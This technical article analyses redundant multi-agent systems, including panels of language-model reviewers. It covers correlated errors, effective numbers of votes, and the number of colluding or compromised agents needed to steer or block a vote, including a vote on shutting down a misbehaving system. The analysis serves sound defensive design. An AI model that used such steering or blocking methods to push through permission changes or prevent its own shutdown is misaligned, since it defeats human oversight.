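# How a few correlated or malicious agents can steer a redundant multi-agent system, and how to prevent it

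## What redundancy protects against, and what it means to steer a group

Redundancy means using several agents for a job that one could do, so that the group survives the failure of some. An agent is anything that takes in information and returns a decision, such as a flight computer, a server with a copy of a database, or a language model that can use tools. Engineers have long built redundant systems out of circuits and computers. Developers now also build them out of language models, which review code, approve changes to servers or judge one another's answers. These groups usually decide by vote, which is reliable when failures are rare and independent but becomes unreliable when the agents share a source of error or someone controls a few of them.

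*The Honest Quorum Problem* (He and Yu, 2026) gives an example in which an operator asks to widen the rights of a deployment account, which software uses to install new versions of a program. The account has read-only access, and the change would let it write to part of a live system. Several AI agents review the request using the same evidence and policy. None of them crashes or lies, and each one proves its identity, follows the voting procedure and answers in time. Enough of them approve the change for it to go through, even though it breaches the isolation of the systems that control the infrastructure.

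### Why three copies help

The case for voting rests on a short calculation. Suppose three agents review a request, each gives the wrong answer with probability p, and the majority decides. The group is wrong if exactly two agents fail or if all three do. There are three possible pairs, and each pair fails while the third agent is right with probability p²(1 − p). All three fail with probability p³. The total is 3p²(1 − p) + p³ = 3p² − 2p³. With p = 0.01, this is about 0.0003, so voting reduces the failure rate from one in 100 to roughly one in 3,400.

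Lyons and Vanderkulk (1962), in *The Use of Triple-Modular Redundancy to Improve Computer Reliability*, derived the same formula for space and military computers as 3R² − 2R³, where R is the probability that a unit works. They concluded that tripling helps most when the units are already reliable, because the leading term is a square. Tripling makes no difference at p = 0.5 and increases errors above that. For example, three agents that are each wrong 60% of the time produce a wrong majority about 65% of the time.

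It also matters whether the vote is taken on each part of the work or only on the whole. A computer that must run for as long as its average time to failure has only a 37% chance of lasting, and tripling the whole machine would lower that to about 31%. Lyons and Vanderkulk proposed dividing the machine into modules and voting after each one. With 60 modules and perfect voting circuits, the chance rises to 95%. A long task done by language models in steps has a similar structure, so voting on each small step should work better than voting once on the finished product, at least where someone can specify what a correct step looks like.

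The formula depends on two assumptions. One is that agents fail independently, so one agent's failure doesn't change the probability that another fails. Suppose instead that a tenth of each agent's failures come from a cause that makes all three fail at once. Each agent still fails one time in a hundred, but the group now fails with probability of about 0.0012, four times the probability for independent agents. Adding agents barely helps, because the shared cause alone contributes 0.001 however many there are.

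Designs already in use rely on this assumption. *The Star Chamber*, a code-review tool described on Mozilla.ai's blog, sends the same code to models from three providers, by default Claude, GPT and Gemini, and gives the highest confidence to problems that all of them flag. The models can't copy each other because none sees what the others found, but only measurement can show whether models from different companies make the same mistakes for other reasons.

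The other assumption is that nobody chooses the failures. A probability describes what happens over many ordinary occasions, so it doesn't describe what happens when an attacker causes failures deliberately. An attacker who controls two of three agents can make the group answer wrongly every time, whatever p is. Even without controlling any agents, an attacker who has found the one request in a hundred that fools all three can submit that request.

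For this reason, fault-tolerant computing often replaces the probability with a count. Schneider's *Implementing Fault-Tolerant Services Using the State Machine Approach* (1990) calls a system t fault tolerant if it meets its specification as long as no more than t of its components become faulty. The number of agents in the group is usually written n, and the largest number of faulty agents it can survive is written f (Schneider's t). As Schneider points out, this limit depends on the architecture, not on how reliable each component is. Stating f makes explicit the assumption that no more than f agents will be faulty, but the designer still has to argue that f is large enough.

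### Crash, correlated and Byzantine faults

In a *crash fault*, the mildest case, an agent stops and sends nothing more, but it never sends anything false. For example, a reviewer might stop responding because its provider has an outage.

A *Byzantine fault* is arbitrary behaviour, including lying, telling different agents different things and coordinating with others. For example, a reviewer controlled by an attacker might report "approve" to one colleague and "reject" to another so that their tallies differ. The name comes from *The Byzantine Generals Problem* (Lamport, Shostak and Pease, 1982), which describes generals camped around an enemy city who must agree on a plan by messenger, although some of them are traitors. A damaged component can do the same harm without malice if it sends a marginal electrical signal that some receivers read as 0 and others as 1.

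A *correlated fault* affects several agents together because they share a cause, such as a model, a prompt, a data source or a provider. "Crash" and "Byzantine" describe what a failed agent does, not whether other agents fail with it, so either kind of fault can also be correlated.

The textbook case is Ariane 5 flight 501, the European launcher's maiden flight, which broke up on 4 June 1996, about 40 seconds into the flight sequence. The rocket carried two inertial reference systems, units that measure its attitude and motion. One was active, and the other was a backup that the on-board computer could switch to. According to the Ariane 501 Inquiry Board's *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996), the two had identical hardware and software, most of it carried over from Ariane 4. One software routine, which served no purpose after lift-off, converted a value related to horizontal velocity from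 a 64-bit number to a 16-bit one. Ariane 5 built up horizontal speed faster than Ariane 4, and the value became too large for 16 bits. The unit then reported a failure and shut down its processor, as its specification required after any such error.

The standby unit had shut down for the same reason one data cycle (72 milliseconds) earlier, so the computer had nothing to switch to. When the active unit failed, it sent diagnostic output instead of going silent. The computer read that output as flight data and swung the engine nozzles to their limits.

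The board traced the shutdown rule to the Ariane programme's habit of designing only against random hardware failures. The rule is sensible for those failures, because a broken unit should hand over to a healthy one. On flight 501, it shut down two units with working hardware. A third unit running the same software would have processed the same number and shut down too.

Agents built on language models can share much more than code. *The Illusion of Independent Quorums* (He and Yu, 2026) gives the example of a panel of five reviewers that needs three approvals, where one out-of-date monitoring feed reaches three of the reviewers. That feed could account for all three approvals, and giving each reviewer a different model would not remove it. *When eight AI reviewers agree on the wrong answer* (Newsroom America, 2026) describes a similar result from an experiment on peer review. After reading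 reviews written by AI systems, nine AI adjudicators unanimously recommended a paper that a conference had rejected, but a majority of them sided with the conference when they read the human reviews.

The reviewers in such cases are *honest agents*, meaning they follow the rules of the system. An honest agent can still be mistaken. Much of the confusion about this comes from the older literature, where "honest" or "nonfaulty" usually also implied "correct".

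### What the same seven agents can survive

How many faulty agents a group can tolerate depends on the kind of fault and on who combines the answers. With seven agents, the limit can be six, three, or two.

| What a faulty agent may do | How the group gets its answer | Agents needed for f faults | Faults that seven agents survive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop, without sending anything false | Anyone takes any answer that arrives | f + 1 | 6 |
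| Lie | A trusted counter takes the majority | 2f + 1 | 3 |
| Lie, and tell different agents different things | The agents agree among themselves, without signed messages | 3f + 1 | 2 |

Schneider explains the reasoning for both crashes and majority voting. If agents can only crash, every answer that arrives is correct, so one survivor is enough, provided the system can tell a stopped agent from a slow one. When agents must agree on an ongoing series of decisions over a network with unpredictable delays, standard protocols need a majority of them to keep running, even if none of them lie. If agents can lie, a single answer can't be trusted on its own, but in a group of seven, four correct answers outvote three false ones.

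The trusted counter limits each liar to one vote and shows everyone the same vote. Without it, the honest agents may each end up with a different tally. Lamport and colleagues proved that, without signatures, the group then needs more than two-thirds of its members to be loyal. The proof builds on the smallest case, in which an honest agent hears conflicting reports from two others and cannot tell which is lying. However, an attacker who controls the program that tallies the votes can steer the group without controlling any agents.

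All three figures assume that each failure affects only one agent. Schneider states this assumption and justifies it by the physical and electrical isolation of the processors. If a single cause makes four of the seven agents lie, it defeats a majority vote that could have survived three agents lying independently.

They also assume that agents that haven't failed give the right answer. This is reasonable for ordinary software, because copies of a deterministic program produce the same output if they start in the same state and process the same requests in the same order. But two honest language models may well disagree when given the same request. A group of seven such agents can therefore tolerate at most three liars, and only if the other four all answer correctly.

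### Steering and blocking

A few agents *steer* a group when they make it adopt the outcome they want, and *block* it when they only stop it from deciding. Lamport and colleagues described something like steering when they required that a small number of traitors should not be able to make the loyal generals adopt a bad plan. They did not formalise this condition because that would require defining a bad plan. They argued informally that under majority voting, a few traitors can change the outcome only when the loyal generals are almost evenly split, in which case neither plan can be called bad.

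That is reasonable for generals facing a real dilemma, but not for reviewers of a permission change. The reviewers may be evenly split because half of them missed the flaw, and then one liar is enough to push through a plainly bad change.

The *steering number* is the smallest number of agents that can together decide the outcome under a stated decision rule and with a stated probability of success. Suppose seven agents review a harmful request, four approvals pass it, and each honest agent wrongly approves with probability 0.1, independently of the others. Four colluding agents always succeed. Three need at least one of the four honest agents to approve by mistake, which happens about 34% of the time. Two need at least two mistakes among five honest agents, which happens about 8% of the time. The steering number is therefore four if the attacker wants certainty and three if a one-in-three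 chance is enough. An attacker who can resubmit a refused request for a fresh review can accept a lower chance of success on each attempt, and may therefore need fewer agents.

A decision's *quorum* is the number of matching votes it needs. If q of n agents must approve, then n − q + 1 agents can block approval by withholding their votes. With a quorum of four out of seven, blocking takes four agents. Raising the quorum to six means that an attacker must control six agents to guarantee approval, but any two agents can then block it. Two provider outages would also block it, even without an attacker.

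Whether this is a good trade depends on what happens when the group fails to decide. If an undecided permission request lapses, blocking causes some delay. But if the group is voting on whether to shut down a misbehaving system, an attacker who wants it to keep running only has to block the decision, so blocking has the same effect as steering.

A group should have three properties despite its faulty members. *Agreement* means that the honest agents decide the same thing, *validity* means that their decision is acceptable by a stated standard, and *liveness* means that they eventually decide. In the case of the deployment account, the reviewers had agreement and liveness but lacked validity, and no check on identities, signatures or vote counts would have revealed that problem.

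Of these properties, crashes threaten only liveness, while Byzantine agents can attack all three. Honest mistakes threaten validity if they converge on one wrong answer and liveness if they scatter, since no answer may then get enough votes, as He and Yu observe in their analysis of the honest quorum. Steering does not correspond exactly to a violation of any one property. If a few agents always get their favourite among several acceptable suppliers, they have steered the group even though every supplier chosen was valid.

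This suggests an order of work for someone designing such a group or judging whether it is safe. The first step is to measure how independently the agents fail, because the number of agents is not very informative until one knows how many of them a single cause can affect. The next is to calculate the steering number for the actual decision rule and any discussion before the vote. Choosing defences makes sense only after that, because a defence that raises the number against lying agents, such as a higher quorum, may make it easier to block decisions and may do nothing about a bad data feed that every agent reads. The last step is to plant faulty agents in the finished system and test whether the number holds.

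## Measuring how independently the agents fail

In the example of three agents that each fail one time in 100, a shared cause behind a tenth of each agent's failures made the group fail four times as often. Safety engineers call the fraction of failures that come from a shared cause β, and have had methods for estimating it since the 1970s. Language models need closer measurement because two models can make the same mistake without sharing any component an inspector could identify.

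### The beta factor

K. N. Fleming introduced the *beta-factor model* in 1975, and Rausand and Lundteigen, in *Common Cause Failures (CCFs)*, call it perhaps the most common approach across industries. The model divides each component's failures into a fraction β that strikes every copy at once and a remainder in which each copy fails by itself. If an agent fails with probability p, the shared part is βp and the agent's own part is a = (1 − β)p. Three agents deciding by majority then fail with a probability of about

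βp + 3a² − 2a³.

With p = 0.01 and β = 0.1, as in that example, the first term is 0.001 and the other two add 0.00024, for a total of about 0.0012. Going from three agents to five reduces the contribution from independent failures to about 0.000007 but doesn't change the 0.001 from shared failures. Halving β to 0.05 helps more. It reduces the failure probability with three agents to about 0.0008, which is below the 0.001 that would remain at β = 0.1 with any number of agents.

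The model assumes that every shared failure makes every copy fail, so the shared term is the same however the copies vote, as Rausand and Lundteigen show by comparing two voting arrangements. It therefore can't represent a stale data feed that reaches only three of seven reviewers. Later models assign a separate probability to each number of simultaneous failures, but they require estimates of more quantities.

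Engineers often get β from a checklist. The one in IEC 61508, an international standard for electronic safety systems, has 37 questions on topics such as physical separation, diversity of design and staff training. The score sets β between 0.5% and 5% for a safety system's logic unit and between 1% and 10% for sensors and valves. Rausand and Lundteigen report complaints that many questions are ambiguous and that nobody has explained the scores.

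Rausand and Lundteigen's more useful advice is to separate the *root cause* of a shared failure from the *coupling factor*, the property that exposes several components to it. On Ariane 5 flight 501, the root cause was an unprotected number conversion, and the coupling factor was that both inertial units ran the same software. Other coupling factors they list are shared procedures, staff, location and environment. For language-model agents, the list would include the base model, the prompt, the retrieved documents, the tools and the provider. A designer can use such a list to look for coupling factors, but needs data to estimate β.

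### Programs written separately that failed together

The obvious way to remove a coupling factor is to build the copies differently. In *N-version programming*, several teams write a program from the same specification without consulting each other, and the system decides its output by a vote among the programs. Because of its cost, the technique was used mostly in safety-critical work. The Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) reports that people have begun experimenting with it again now that language models write code cheaply. An experiment from the 1980s is therefore now relevant to a new group of developers.

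*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested whether separately written programs fail independently. Students at the University of Virginia and the University of California, Irvine, wrote 27 versions of a program that makes a missile-launch decision. After each version had passed 200 acceptance tests, Knight and Leveson ran all 27 on one million inputs generated to resemble realistic use and recorded which versions failed on each.

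Six of the program versions never failed, the average failure rate was 0.0007, and the worst version failed on 0.9% of inputs. But the versions failed together far too often for their failures to be independent, and a statistical test rejected independence at the 99% confidence level. Groups of three voting versions failed at an average rate of 0.00004. If the versions had failed independently, that rate would have been at most 0.0000015 (three times the square of 0.0007), so assuming independence understates the failure rate by a factor of more than twenty. Voting still reduced the average failure rate to about one-seventeenth of a single version's.

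The faults behind these coincidences often looked unrelated and were sometimes in entirely different parts of the programs. A participant with more than ten years of professional experience made errors that coincided with those of a student at the other university who had no professional experience.

Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, had already explained how programs can fail together more often than independence predicts, even when their programmers have no contact. Let θ(x) be the proportion of all possible programmers whose version would fail on input x. The versions written by two randomly chosen programmers both fail on x with probability θ(x)², so their joint failure rate over all inputs is the average of θ². If their failures were independent, that rate would be the square of the average of θ. The actual rate is higher by the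 variance of θ, which is zero only if every input is equally hard.

Failures can be correlated even when neither causes the other. Suppose two coins are tossed under the same condition, chosen at random from two equally likely ones. Each coin lands tails with probability 0.4 under one condition and 0.6 under the other. Overall, each coin lands tails half the time, but both land tails 26% of the time, instead of the 25% expected if they were independent. Similarly, keeping programmers apart prevents copying, but they can still make mistakes on the same input if it is one that most people would handle wrongly.

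According to the same theory, adding versions helps on inputs that fewer than half of all programmers would get wrong, because a large enough group will almost always outvote the mistake. But each added version makes a wrong majority more likely when more than half would get the input wrong. As the group grows, its failure rate approaches the proportion of inputs that most programmers would get wrong, plus half the proportion that exactly half would get wrong.

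Algirdas Avizienis of UCLA, a leading advocate of N-version programming, and several of his former students disputed the experiment. They argued that it measured a casual classroom process, with too little testing and too small a problem, and that a disciplined process would have removed most of the faults. They cited a UCLA study of six programs in six languages, in which the programmers removed 82 faults before acceptance and only one pair of those faults was identical.

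Knight and Leveson, in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, answered that counting identical faults cannot settle whether versions fail independently, because different faults can cause failures on the same input. They found no test of independence in the publications on the UCLA study. They also noted that UCLA's 64-page specification prescribed the algorithms, whereas their own six-page specification stated only what the program had to do, which left more room for diversity. A separate NASA experiment with 20 versions and 921,000 inputs also rejected independence.

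The reply is convincing on whether versions fail independently, because independence is a statistical property and only Knight and Leveson's side had tested for it. It is less clear how much harm the dependence does. In the NASA experiment, single versions failed at a rate of 0.006 and groups of three at 0.0002, which is only about twice the rate expected under independence. Knight and Leveson limited their conclusion to the program they had studied.

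### How many votes a correlated group is worth

Much of the confidence in voting goes back to a theorem that the Marquis de Condorcet published in 1785. If each voter is right more than half the time and the voters err independently, the majority becomes more accurate as the group grows, approaching 100%. When each voter is right 60% of the time, the majority is right 65% of the time in a group of three, 73% in a group of nine and about 98% in a group of 101.

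Correlation slows this improvement and eventually stops it. Give each agent a score of 1 on a question if it is wrong and 0 if it is right. If each agent is wrong with probability p, its score has variance p(1 − p). Let ρ be the average correlation between two agents' scores, so that ρ = 0 when errors are unrelated and ρ = 1 when the agents always fail together. The share of wrong votes in a group of n is the sum of the scores divided by n. Its variance includes n individual variances and n(n − 1) covariances of ρp(1 − p) each, all divided by n²:

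p(1 − p)(1 + (n − 1)ρ) / n.

With m independent agents, the variance would be p(1 − p)/m. Setting the two expressions equal and solving for m gives the *effective number of votes*, which is how many independent voters would carry as much information as the actual, correlated ones:

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ).

As n grows, the effective number of independent votes approaches 1/ρ. Seven agents with ρ = 0.1 are equivalent to 4.4 independent votes, and adding more agents can't raise that above ten. With ρ = 0.4, seven agents are equivalent to 2.1 votes, and the limit is 2.5. In the beta-factor model, ρ and β are nearly equal when failures are rare, so a β of 10% corresponds to a correlation of about 0.1.

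The formula compares how much the share of wrong votes varies, so it doesn't directly give the chance of a wrong majority. Its result is also different from the steering number. If nine agents are worth two independent votes, they still cast nine votes, so an attacker who controls two of the agents does not automatically control the outcome.

### Nine judges from seven families

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) applied this formula to a panel of nine language models: GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, Llama 4 Maverick and Scout, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Qwen3-32B, Mistral Large 3 and DeepSeek-V3. Each model read 1,000 pairs of sentences and judged whether the first implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. One hundred people had labelled each pair, and Kohli took their majority label as the correct answer. By that standard, each model was wrong on between 28% and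 36% of the pairs.

The average correlation between two judges' errors was 0.391, so the nine judges were equivalent to 2.18 independent votes. The first five alone were equivalent to 1.96, and a larger panel with the same correlation could reach at most about 2.6.

The panel's majority was right on 72.0% of the sentence pairs, while Qwen3-32B alone was right on 71.8%. Kohli simulated how the same judges would have done if they had made their mistakes independently. For each pair, the simulation drew every judge's vote separately, using that judge's record of mistakes on pairs of similar difficulty, and took the majority. The simulated panel was right about 94% of the time.

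All nine judges were wrong on 51 pairs, when fewer than one such pair would be expected if their errors were independent. The judges were unanimous on 319 pairs and right on 290 of them, or 90.9%, whereas nine independent judges would have been right on about 99.98% of their unanimous verdicts. If a designer accepted unanimous approvals without further checks, at this rate one in eleven of those verdicts would be wrong.

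Kohli repeated the test on three other sets of questions, the last of which asks which of two answers to a request is better.

| Question set | Effective votes of nine judges | Panel accuracy | Best single judge | Predicted for independent judges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI (the 1,000 pairs above) | 2.18 | 72.0% | 71.8% | 94.0% |
| SNLI | 2.35 | 77.7% | 84.2% | 91.7% |
| AlphaNLI | 2.48 | 88.7% | 91.2% | 96.3% |
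| RewardBench | 1.99 | 92.7% | 95.5% | 99.5% |

The comparison with the best judge is a little unfair to the panel, because identifying the best judge requires the correct answers. But even weighting the judges' votes by accuracy, or by an established statistical method for combining labels from unreliable annotators, closed at most 11% of the gap between the panel and a simulated version of it whose judges err independently.

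Rewording the prompt, reversing the order of the labels or adding randomness to the answers also made little difference, leaving the effective number of votes between 2.15 and 2.18. Asking the models to reason step by step lowered it to 1.94, and Kohli suggests that shared reasoning amplifies shared errors.

Kohli tested whether the judges' errors were correlated because the judges all failed on the hard questions, as Eckhardt and Lee's programmers did. The test shuffled each judge's errors among questions on which the human annotators had disagreed to a similar degree. This preserves each judge's error rate and its tendency to fail on contested questions but breaks any other link between judges. The correlation dropped from 0.391 to 0.060, so most of it comes from something other than the questions being hard for people.

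That does not contradict Eckhardt and Lee. Their theory defines difficulty relative to the population that supplies the agents, and a sentence pair can be easy for people but hard for every current model. On the pairs that all nine judges got wrong, for example, half of the mistakes were contradictions that the judges saw but the annotators didn't. One can call this shared error or difficulty, depending on whose difficulty one measures, but it makes the vote less accurate by the same amount either way.

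The more serious doubt concerns the answer key. Where annotators split almost evenly, a model that picks the second most popular label may not really be wrong, and nine models that pick it together will seem to share more errors than they do. Kohli therefore separately analyzed 179 pairs on which at least 80% of the annotators agreed. On those pairs the panel was worth 2.67 votes, which is better but still far from nine. The models date from 2024 and 2025, and all four question sets involve choosing between fixed labels, so the figure of two votes may not apply to newer models or to work such as code review.

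### Sharing the same wrong answer

Two agents that are both wrong can still disagree if there is more than one wrong answer. This matters in a vote because different wrong answers tend to leave the group without a decision, while identical ones can win a majority. One of Avizienis's students made a related objection to Knight and Leveson, who had counted a group of programs as failed whenever most of them failed, whether or not their outputs matched. Knight and Leveson replied that a program that produces no output when one is required has also failed. The objection has more force for a panel of reviewers whose undecided requests lapse.

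*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg et al., 2025) measured how often two models choose the same wrong answer when both are wrong. Across 71 models on a Stanford leaderboard with four-option questions, the rate was 60%, compared with 33% if models picked among the wrong options at random. Across 349 models on a HuggingFace leaderboard with mostly ten-option questions, it was 42%, compared with 13% at random. Models from the same company or with the same architecture agreed on wrong answers more often. So did more accurate models, even after controlling for those shared features. On this evidence, replacing every agent with a more accurate one lowers the error rate but makes the remaining errors more alike.

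*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues, 2026) found a stronger effect with newer models, including GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5. The study gave 305 four-option questions to 15 models. When models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of all 15 was right on 84.3% of the questions, while Gemini 3.1 Pro alone was right on 90.5%.

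In Manrique and colleagues' table, the average model scored about 75% and majority voting scored ten points higher, so their conclusion that voting doesn't help is too strong. The vote scored lower than Gemini partly because errors coincided and partly because ten of the 15 models scored below 80%. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, but 15 models guessing at random among four options would include at least one right answer 98.7% of the time. The 98.4% figure therefore doesn't support the paper's inference that the group collectively "knows" the answer.

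A low correlation is also worth less than it seems if the agents are often wrong. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, split the rate at which two models accept the same false claim into two parts. If the models accept false claims with probabilities p₁ and p₂, and ρ is the correlation between those errors, both accept a false claim with probability

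p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂)).

The first part depends only on the error rates, and the second adds the effect of correlation. If two models are each wrong 10% of the time and their errors have a correlation of 0.4, both are wrong on 4.6% of false claims. Replacing one of them with a model that is wrong 20% of the time, but whose errors have a correlation of only 0.2 with the other's, lowers this only slightly, to 4.4%.

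Gorbett and colleagues found something similar when they compared pairs of 15 open-weight models on five sets of claims. They read each model's verdict from its internal activations with two kinds of simple classifier. With one kind, pairing models from different families instead of the same family lowered the average correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the rate of shared errors only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With the other, the correlation also fell, but shared errors rose slightly, from 8.4% to 8.9%.

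Kohli's results are similar. Pairs of judges from the same company had correlations of about 0.44, and pairs from different companies averaged 0.39. The three most correlated pairs each combined judges from different companies, and Claude and Gemini had the highest correlation, at 0.60. Keeping only the best judge from each of the seven families reduced the panel's value to 1.93 votes. Different brand names are therefore poor evidence that panel members are independent, although running one model seven times would presumably be worse.

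### What an average correlation misses

Eckhardt and Lee doubted that a single correlation coefficient could describe how a group fails together, and a constructed example supports them. Suppose there are two groups in which every agent is wrong on one request in 100. In the first, a shared cause makes all the agents fail together on about 0.09% of requests, and otherwise they fail independently. In the second, a tenth of the requests are hard, and each agent fails on those with probability 0.1, independently of the others, and never fails on the rest. The correlation between two agents is 0.09 in both groups, so 25 agents are equivalent to 7.9 independent votes in both, yet the two groups' majorities fail at very different rates.

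| Source of the correlation | Majority of 3 fails | Majority of 25 fails |
|---|---|---|
| A rare cause that hits every agent | 0.0012 | 0.0009 |
| Requests that are moderately hard for every agent | 0.0028 | 0.00000002 |

With three agents, a majority fails as soon as two do, so information about pairs is nearly enough to predict the outcome. With 25 agents, a majority fails only when at least 13 fail at once, and the correlation between pairs isn't enough to predict how often that happens. A low correlation can also make the system look safer than it is. In Eckhardt and Lee's example, no input causes more than a tenth of programmers' versions to fail, and the correlation between two versions is only about 0.03. Yet it takes 17 versions to bring the failure rate below one in a billion, when five would be enough if the versions failed independently.

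A test may also miss a rare shared failure. In the first group, a test with 1,000 requests has a 40% chance of containing none of the requests on which every agent fails, and the measured correlation would then be close to zero. Using more requests would help only if the cause of the failure is present during the test. It would not reveal a failure caused by a monitoring feed that is up to date on the day of the test and stale a month later.

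Rausand and Lundteigen describe *explicit modelling*, which adds each known shared cause to the calculation with its own probability. If a feed that reaches most of the reviewers is out of date 0.1% of the time, and stale data would lead them to approve a bad request, the designer adds 0.001 to the failure rate regardless of the measured correlation. The 0.1% figure covers only accidents, because an attacker who can make the feed stale can do so at any time.

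### A procedure for measuring independence

The test questions should come from the group's actual work, and the correct answers should come from a source other than the agents. Kohli avoided a newer version of RewardBench because GPT-4o and Claude had supplied some of its answers, which would have made the test circular. A group that reviews permission requests could be tested on past requests whose consequences are known and on harmful requests written by security staff. The harmful requests need a separate analysis because shared approvals of them let an attacker steer the group, while shared refusals of legitimate requests only delay work.

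The number of questions needed depends on how often the agents fail. Kohli's estimate stabilized after about 200 questions, but those judges were wrong a third of the time. Agents that are wrong 1% of the time would make only about two errors each on 200 questions, too few to estimate a correlation. As a rule of thumb, if the whole group never fails in N questions, its true failure rate could still be as high as about 3/N (with 95% confidence). Ruling out a rate of 0.001 therefore takes about 3,000 questions with no group failures. Choosing hard questions yields more errors for the same effort, but the resulting rates no longer describe ordinary use.

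The test should run the agents with the prompts, tools and data sources they will use in deployment, because clean, identical inputs would leave out the effect of shared data sources. It should record each agent's answers before any discussion. Otherwise, it will measure how much the agents influence one another as well as how alike they are.

Each agent then gets an *error vector*, a list with a 1 for each question it got wrong and a 0 for each it got right. The correlation between two such vectors, called the phi coefficient, is the rate at which both agents are wrong minus p₁p₂, divided by √(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂)), where p₁ and p₂ are the agents' error rates. It is undefined for an agent that made no errors. Comparing answers instead of errors would exaggerate the dependence, since two accurate agents agree on most questions because both are right.

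When agents report probabilities, their errors can be correlated even if they share no misconception. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions, where the error is the forecast probability minus the outcome (1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't). On this measure, two forecasters who answer 50% to every question have perfectly correlated errors, because they make the same forecasts about the same outcomes. Averaging their forecasts would gain nothing, so the correlation is still real.

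Someone should also read every question that all or nearly all of the agents got wrong. When Manrique and colleagues did this, they found questions about a document the models had not received, questions about court rulings too recent for the models to know, and one question with a misprinted answer. A misprint makes good agents look correlated, but a missing document may be the kind of shared cause of failure that the group will encounter in deployment.

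A report on the group's independence should then contain:

- the error rate of each agent, separately for harmful and legitimate requests;
- the average correlation between pairs and the highest one, since a very high value may mean that two agents are nearly the same model;
- the effective number of votes, with an interval obtained by resampling the questions many times and recalculating;
- the number of questions on which no agent was wrong, one was wrong, two were wrong, and so on up to all of them, next to the numbers that independence predicts;
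- how often wrong agents gave the same wrong answer;
- the accuracy of the group's decision, of its best member and of its unanimous decisions;
- the known shared causes that the test could not include, with an estimated probability for each.

Kohli recommends caution when the effective number of votes is less than half the number of agents. For nine agents, that happens once the average correlation exceeds 0.125. The count of simultaneous errors is at least as important as the effective number of votes, because it directly measures how often a given quorum would have passed a wrong answer. A designer can use it to set an approval threshold that allows for shared mistakes.

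Gorbett and colleagues describe a way to find a minimum rate of shared error between two models when nobody has the correct answers. They show each model a claim and its opposite in separate questions, for example that 61 is smaller than 72 and that 61 is larger than 72. A model that accepts both must be wrong about one, so two models that both accept both claims share an error. Their rate of shared error is at least as high as the rate at which this happens. On three of the question sets, between 8% and 37% of the claims that two models both accepted were false, and the method could prove that between 2% and 11% were false without using the answers. It can't detect a shared error when both models accept the same false claim and reject its opposite, so a low result is not evidence that they fail independently.

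All these figures describe specific model versions. A provider's update can change several agents at once, so the measurement has to be repeated whenever a model, a shared prompt or a data source changes.

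## Counting the agents needed to swing a single vote

A designer who knows how often the agents are wrong, separately and together, can calculate how many of them an attacker needs. The simplest case is one round of voting in which each agent answers yes or no without seeing the other votes, all votes count equally, and the majority decides. In a group of 101, any 51 agents that vote the same way win, however the others vote. An attacker who will settle for a high probability of winning may need far fewer, depending on how the other agents vote.

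### When the other votes are like coin flips

Suppose a question is so evenly balanced that each honest agent independently votes yes with probability 0.5. Each vote then has a variance of 1/4, so the number of yes votes among n agents has a variance of n/4 and a standard deviation of √n/2. With 101 agents, the standard deviation is about five votes. The count averages 50.5 and falls between 46 and 55 about two-thirds of the time.

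Now suppose k of the agents agree to vote yes. They would have cast k/2 yes votes on average anyway, so the agreement adds k/2 votes to the expected count. The votes of the other n − k agents have a standard deviation of √(n − k)/2. Dividing the first number by the second shows that the bloc has an advantage of k/√(n − k) standard deviations, so it wins with a probability of about

Φ(k/√(n − k)),

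where Φ(z) is the probability that a normally distributed quantity is less than z standard deviations above its mean. For ten agents out of 101, the advantage is 1.05 standard deviations, and the bloc wins about 85% of the time. It needs 41 yes votes from the other 91 agents, which cast 45.5 on average. A bloc of twenty wins about 99% of the time.

This is the *square-root rule*. In a large group, a bloc of √n agents wins about 84% of such votes, and one of 2√n agents wins about 98%. The bloc's share of the group shrinks as the group grows. In a group of 10,001, a bloc of 100 is 1% of the members, while a bloc would need 5,001 members to be certain of winning.

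A single agent changes the outcome only when the others split evenly, which 100 coin-flipping agents do 8% of the time. *Square root voting system, optimal threshold and π* (2011) follows an argument by Penrose to derive that, with n voters, one voter's chance of being decisive falls in proportion to 1/√n.

These figures apply when the attacker picks the agents before the vote. An attacker who can watch the votes arrive and then convert agents that voted no needs about half as many, because every conversion changes a vote. With 101 agents, converting five this way is enough 84% of the time.

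The square-root scale also applies to votes with more than two options. Earlier work had shown that coalitions much smaller than √n are almost always powerless and that much larger ones can almost always elect whomever they like. *A Smooth Transition from Powerlessness to Absolute Power* (Mossel, Procaccia and Rácz, 2012) examines coalitions of c√n voters in elections with any fixed number of candidates. It proves that, for nearly all common voting rules, the probability of control rises smoothly with c, so there is no critical size just below which a group is safe.

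The theorem is more useful for showing how coalition size scales with the number of agents, n, than for calculating actual sizes. For a two-way vote with both outcomes equally likely, it guarantees that a coalition of about 115√n agents can force either outcome with 95% probability. That is more than the whole group unless the group has over 13,000 members. For majority rule, direct calculation gives about 2√n.

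### When honest agents lean towards the right answer

Reviewers are usually better than coin flips. Suppose, as in the example for Condorcet's theorem, that each honest agent is right with probability 0.6, independently of the others. A majority vote of 101 honest agents is then wrong about 2% of the time. If ten of the 101 always vote for the wrong answer, the group needs 51 right votes from the remaining 91 agents. Those agents cast 54.6 right votes on average, but they cast fewer than 51 about 19% of the time, and the majority is then wrong.

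Ten agents therefore do a lot of damage, but they no longer win most votes. To have an even chance, the attackers must cancel the honest agents' lean. If each honest agent is right with probability p, they cast p(n − k) right votes on average, and the attackers draw level when this equals n/2. Solving for k gives

k = n(2p − 1)/(2p).

This number is proportional to n. It is one-sixth of the group when p = 0.6, four-ninths when p = 0.9, and half when honest agents are always right. Random variation grows only with √n, while the lean grows with n, so the lean dominates in a large group.

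| Agents in the group | Attackers needed for certainty | For a 95% chance, if the others flip coins | For a 95% chance, if the others are right 60% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
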